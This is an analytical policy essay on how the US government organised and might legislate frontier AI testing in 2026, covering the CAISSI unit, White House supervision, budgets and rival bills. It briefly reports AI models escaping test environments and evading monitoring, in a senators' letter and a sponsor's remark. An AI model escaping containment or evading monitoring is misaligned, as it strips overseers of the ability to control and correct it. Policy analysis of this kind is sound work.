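On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Another member is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

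Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described Ferguson as a joint head of the force and also named the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for it. The deadline is about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

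The June order gave Clayton's organisation, ODNI, no named role, so his appointment gave its director a much bigger role in AI policy. But his new job was to coordinate, and Trump announced no testing centre in ODNI or new power over developers.

The force may influence the choice of venue more through its report, because a group that decides what the federal government is responsible for can also recommend who should do the work. Neither published list of members included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though both lists may have been incomplete. If he was not a member, the department that employed the testers was not represented in the group best placed to decide their future. Sacks, who had opposed the June review, was a member. In November the White House said Trump had also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks.

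### Who the testers answer to

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing unit, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Reuters relayed the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

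The Associated Press published a similar but vaguer account in November. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the former officials did not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

| Event | Who said so | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force | Trump, publicly | Confirmed |
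| Companies signed a voluntary accord | Trump, publicly | Confirmed |
| The testing framework is finished | A White House official | Probably true, since companies saw a draft; text unpublished |
| Three CAISSI officials will report to Kratsios and Cairncross | An unnamed White House official | Unconfirmed plan |
| Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit in April | An unnamed senior Commerce official | Unconfirmed |
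| CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials | Unconfirmed |

Some change in supervision probably happened, since the October and November accounts rely on different people. Its extent is much less certain, because the October account describes a plan to move staff, while the November one describes a request that could have left them in the Commerce Department. No public statement appears to have settled the matter by early December.

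An informal arrangement would leave the testers with the same employer and budget. It would also be easy to reverse, and a senator who disliked it would find it hard to challenge because there might be no written order to object to.

The officials quoted in October also gave different explanations. The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the unit six months earlier, which would have been in April. That account is hard to reconcile with reports from May that Commerce officials were fighting Cairncross's plan for a rival centre. Lutnick may have been willing to share control to keep the unit in his department, or the Commerce official may have wanted to make a defeat sound voluntary.

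Under the October plan, the testers would report partly to Cairncross, so it is more plausible than it seemed in May that he was motivated by a desire for more authority. If the plan went ahead, he got much of what he had wanted in May without creating a new centre.

### Independence or influence

Critics told the Associated Press they were worried that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy.

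The worry is reasonable, but the unit already had little independence. The president can fire the head of its department at will, and being part of NIST had not protected the unit from the June instruction to stop publishing.

The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the government's car safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency is also part of a cabinet department, but its findings are harder to suppress, mainly because car buyers expect to see them and the law defines its duties. CAISSI currently has no comparable public audience and its duties are not in statute, so a new supervisor matters more for CAISSI than it would for the car safety agency.

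Others argued that moving the unit closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some basis, because CAISI's main problem in the June dispute over Anthropic's models was that the decision-makers did not have to listen to it. Someone who works for Kratsios or Cairncross is more likely to be in the meetings where officials make such decisions. But only Congress can appropriate money. Moving three senior people out of a very small unit could also leave the remaining testers with even less leadership.

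Both readings can be true, since the unit could gain influence inside the government while outsiders find it harder to know whether to trust its results. Someone who mainly wants officials to hear about a dangerous model before it is released might accept that trade, but someone who wants to check the government's judgement would not.

### What companies and senators asked for

OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support, according to the Associated Press, which fits its 2025 request for a single "front door" to the government in the Commerce Department. A stronger CAISSI would give OpenAI better-informed testers to deal with, and OpenAI could argue that states don't need testers of their own. The unit also cannot stop a release, so OpenAI gives up little by supporting it. But a better-funded tester is more likely to find something embarrassing, and a company that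 only wanted a weak venue could have left this one as it was.

On 13 October, the day after the report about the three officials, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, released a letter about AI safety and cyber defence. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators wanted CAISSI to have enough money and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, and qualified outside testers to add to the government's work.

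The senators did not ask the administration to choose one agency for all testing. Having several testers would make it harder for one official to suppress a bad result, though each would need scarce staff and access to the same models. The senators addressed the letter to Clayton and Kratsios rather than to Lutnick, whose Commerce Department still housed the unit. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, presumably knew this and thought the White House would make the decision.

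### The condition of the unit

By most visible measures, CAISSI was weak at the end of 2026. It still had no permanent director, and other staff had left. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its public reports had stopped.

Almost all of this came before October, so the change in supervision cannot have caused it. The annual appropriation was also no higher than in 2024. Signs that the White House had strengthened the unit would include a permanent director, a much larger budget request and a return to publishing. None had appeared in the public record by early December, but only two months had passed since the change.

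Supporters of a larger unit often point to Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because they use different American figures. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press counts only the money from Congress. The two comparisons imply British budgets of a little under $90 million and about $80 million, respectively.

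The $10 million is the better guide to what the unit can plan on, because the loan covers only two years. Without the loan, the British figure implied by Transformer would be almost nine times the American one.

| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The civilian science and technology ministry |
| Leadership | Acting head, who also runs NIST | Interim director appointed in September 2025, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ |
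| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million, from the press comparisons |
| Staff | Small; recent departures | More than three times as many |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Link to the head of government | Reported supervision by two White House officials | Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser |

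The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. American developers give it their models even though its interim director came from an intelligence agency. This is some evidence against the Commerce officials' prediction in May that companies would hold back if the testers worked for an intelligence agency. But the institute belongs to a civilian ministry, so its experience does not show how companies would behave if GCHQ ran the tests.

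The British institute appears to do better than CAISSI, but both are in civilian departments, so that cannot explain the difference. Money and staff are more obvious explanations. The British government may also have cared more about the subject, and for that reason given its institute a good budget and the institute's chief technology officer a second job advising the prime minister. If so, moving an American unit to a similar place in government would not reproduce the budget or the influence, because both came from political support.

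Developers' safety documents are also an imperfect measure of the testers' work. Companies decide which findings to mention, and CAISSI may have reported some privately or in classified form.

A fairer test of whether location matters would be to leave CAISSI in NIST and give it a budget the size of its British counterpart's. President Biden's 2025 budget request would roughly have done this.

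## Bills that would give AI a permanent agency, 2026

The White House could keep rearranging the testing of frontier models in 2026 because no statute assigned the job to anyone. Starting in June, members of Congress proposed several bills that would do so. The main ones would all assign it to the Commerce Department, but with very different powers.

### From a testing unit to a regulator

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the most modest of these bills, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer judged that the unit would essentially continue its current work, with more stability and a little more money. The bill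 also orders a study of moving the unit out of NIST, to another Commerce office or into its own agency within the department.

Obernolte also wrote a larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Great American AI Act runs to 269 pages, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. AI developers with revenues above $500 million would have to publish safety plans, report accidents to CAISI and allow the audits, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. They would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

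In return, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This would have covered the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and most Democrats thought the clause was too broad. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

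Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents. Large developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an outside evaluator with continuing access to their records. The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits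 and incident reporting, but would leave most other state laws in place.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, had doubts about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and welcomed its narrower preemption. But the sponsors had dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that an employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job for it. Trahan revised the bill in November to create an Office of AI Security in Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary.

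Anthropic had been showing its own draft to a few congressional offices, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. Another 2026 proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was an outline rather than a bill.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | CAISI, in NIST pending a study | CAISI, outside NIST but in Commerce | July: an under secretary in Commerce; November: an Office of AI Security there | Commerce |
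| Powers over developers | None new; testing stays voluntary | Compulsory safety plans, incident reports and audits | Similar duties; the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Compulsory outside evaluation; Commerce can ask a court to block a model |
| Funding | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year | No funding section in the July bill | Developers may pay their evaluators |
| State law | No preemption | Three-year bar on laws about model development | Bar on state rules about frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
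| Supporters | Obernolte; House Science Committee | Obernolte and Trahan | Six sponsors; AVERI, with reservations | Anthropic |
| Critics | None in the committee vote | Roy; most Democrats; Bullock, unless amended | Those who wanted whistleblower protections | AVERI; Encode; Bullock |
| Status, December 2026 | Through committee, not law | Draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its main provisions | Introduced in July, revised in November, not law | Anthropic has promised changes |

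Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Semafor reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress that month to act before it adjourned and to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". Congress had passed none of the bills by early December. They will lapse when the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

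### Appointments, money and evaluators

The bills agree on Commerce, so the practical choice of venue depends on details such as who picks the person in charge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary, who would write the rules and license evaluators. An assistant secretary ranks lower than an under secretary, but a nominee would have to answer senators' questions in public. The White House could not install a permanent replacement as quickly as the administration replaced Collin Burns at CAISI in April.

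Requiring Senate confirmation could leave the director's job empty if the Senate is slow or hostile, and the office has already gone months without a permanent director. It would also give the office little independence, because the president could still dismiss the director.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for CAISI in 2026. Over the bill's six years that comes to $120 million, only a little more than the Great American AI Act would authorise for one year. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the annual amount to $100 million and one to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the unit could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

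The $20 million figure came from a House procedural rule that, according to Transformer, prevents a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The rule therefore limited the scope of the testing unit, although nobody on the Science Committee had argued for a small one. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The July FRONTIER Act would have given the new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, but it set aside no money for the staff to write them.

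Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have private evaluators examine a developer's models. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence from Commerce, while Anthropic's draft would have them register with Commerce and certify themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

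That condition would stop a company from directly buying a passing result, but an evaluator would still want the company's business next year. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing lets Commerce set a minimum standard, but evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient, because developers hire them under the FRONTIER Act too. The sponsors evidently saw the problem, since under the bill Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the evaluators are independent of the industry.

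### A model that fails its evaluation

The bills differ most over who can stop a model. Suppose one of the largest developers has released a model. Its evaluator finds that ordinary users can bypass the safeguards and get otherwise unavailable help with a biological weapon, but the developer disputes the finding.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would hold a federal licence, which in the November version would presumably come from the Office of AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency procedure in the July bill. The evaluator would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then issue a provisional order suspending the model. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this if there was no time. The order could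 cover the developer's internal use of the model as well as public access.

The provisional order would expire after 45 days. To keep the model offline, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

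Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department, but the department could not suspend the model on its own. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The model would stay available until the judge ruled against it.

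Both proposals set the danger threshold at around 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Unlike the other proposal, the FRONTIER Act would stop people from using a model during a legal dispute over it, which is much safer if the evaluator is right. But the developer could lose weeks of sales before a judge heard the case, even if the evaluator was wrong or the secretary was looking for an excuse to punish the company.

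Anthropic's June shutdown lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow on a preliminary determination. But the act would also have given the company a hearing, and Anthropic would have had a good argument because the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes help that is publicly available elsewhere. The company had said that other public models could do what officials feared from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

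Neither proposal would let the evaluator stop the model. A commerce secretary who wanted the model on sale could choose not to act on the evaluator's warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order, but apparently would not be notified of decisions not to issue one.

### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He also thought it would probably make a model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would keep state legislatures and state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen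 the rules. But he thought the draft's provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the weekend after the leak, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said the danger threshold came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it.

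Cimino was less willing to give way on the courts. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, and he compared the procedure to the way officials deal with urgent dangers in workplaces. But he agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody used the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

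Mowshowitz is right about the order of events if the danger is imminent. Anthropic's worry about abuse is also well founded, since a federal judge had found in August that officials punished the company for its speech. A court order that Commerce could obtain within hours, without notice, would largely address both concerns. Cimino's comparison suggests that Anthropic might accept one.

It is also unclear how much the court would protect anybody. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, which Commerce administers. If he is right, a commerce secretary who expected to lose in court could send another letter like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk,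 but an official could cite a different reason.

Anthropic's draft looks like venue shopping by a company that no longer trusted the executive branch. On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models. By the autumn, Anthropic's draft gave the final decision to judges. Hashim draws the same connection.

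The June shutdown cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic preferred courts to agencies before its quarrel with the Trump administration. In 2024 it asked California to drop the state's proposed regulator and let courts judge a company's safety plan after any disaster. Anthropic also could not count on courts to rule in its favor, since the D.C. Circuit had ruled against it three weeks before the leak.

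In November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they include evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-level access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These go well beyond the October draft. It would be harder for a company to hide information from an evaluator who works there than from one who visits, but the public would still need to know who chose the evaluator and who could act on a warning.

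### Commerce, Energy, Defense or State

Some members of the House Science Committee considered moving CAISI to another department, according to Transformer's sources. The study in the AI Security and Innovation Act covers only possible places for it within the Commerce Department.

The case for Commerce is mostly practical. The department already employs the testers, and developers are used to dealing with them. Keeping the work there also avoids a fight over creating a new agency, which the White House opposed in March. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the Great American AI Act would not technically create a new agency, though it would make CAISI much more important.

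The objection to Commerce is that it exists to promote business. Its stated mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" could conflict with CAISI's job of finding reasons for caution. The conflict would be sharper under the FRONTIER Act than under CAISI's voluntary tests, because the commerce secretary would personally decide whether to issue the order.

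Baird (2026), who advised the previous commerce secretary, also points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that NIST is not a regulator. Giving it the power to grant and withdraw licences could make companies less willing to help with its standards. That is a good reason to put a regulator elsewhere in Commerce, but not a reason to put it outside the department.

The arguments about the Energy Department had changed little since Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme there in 2025. The department has national security expertise, but it also partners with AI companies.

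The Defense Department knows most about military uses of AI, but it is also a large customer that spent much of 2026 in court with one of the main developers. A company might reasonably fear that a contract dispute would lead to a bad test result. A military tester would also have little reason to care about dangers that fall mainly on civilians.

The State Department has the best claim if the main task is to persuade other governments to accept American tests or agree on common limits. It has diplomats for that, but it would have to bring in nearly all the technical staff. The need for foreign agreement seems a better reason to give State a part in the work than to have it run a testing laboratory.

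A few people wanted to create a new federal agency. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for one in September, along with certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. A new agency would avoid the existing departments' conflicts, but it would take longer to set up and would start without CAISI's staff unless Congress transferred them.

The Science Committee's own influence is one reason to expect a study before CAISI moves out of NIST. The committee handled the bill that keeps CAISI there for now, but it shares the FRONTIER Act, which would create a regulator, with the Energy and Commerce Committee.

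Bullock told Transformer over the summer that he expected "punctuated equilibria" in AI policy too, and that Congress might do little until "some scary thing happens". Several alarming incidents followed within weeks and probably drew attention to the FRONTIER Act, but no committee had approved it by September. Baird wanted Congress to set up a commission that would report within six months, so that the new Congress could work from its findings. Another proposal would instead create a Senate select committee dedicated to AI, much as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was once dedicated to nuclear power.
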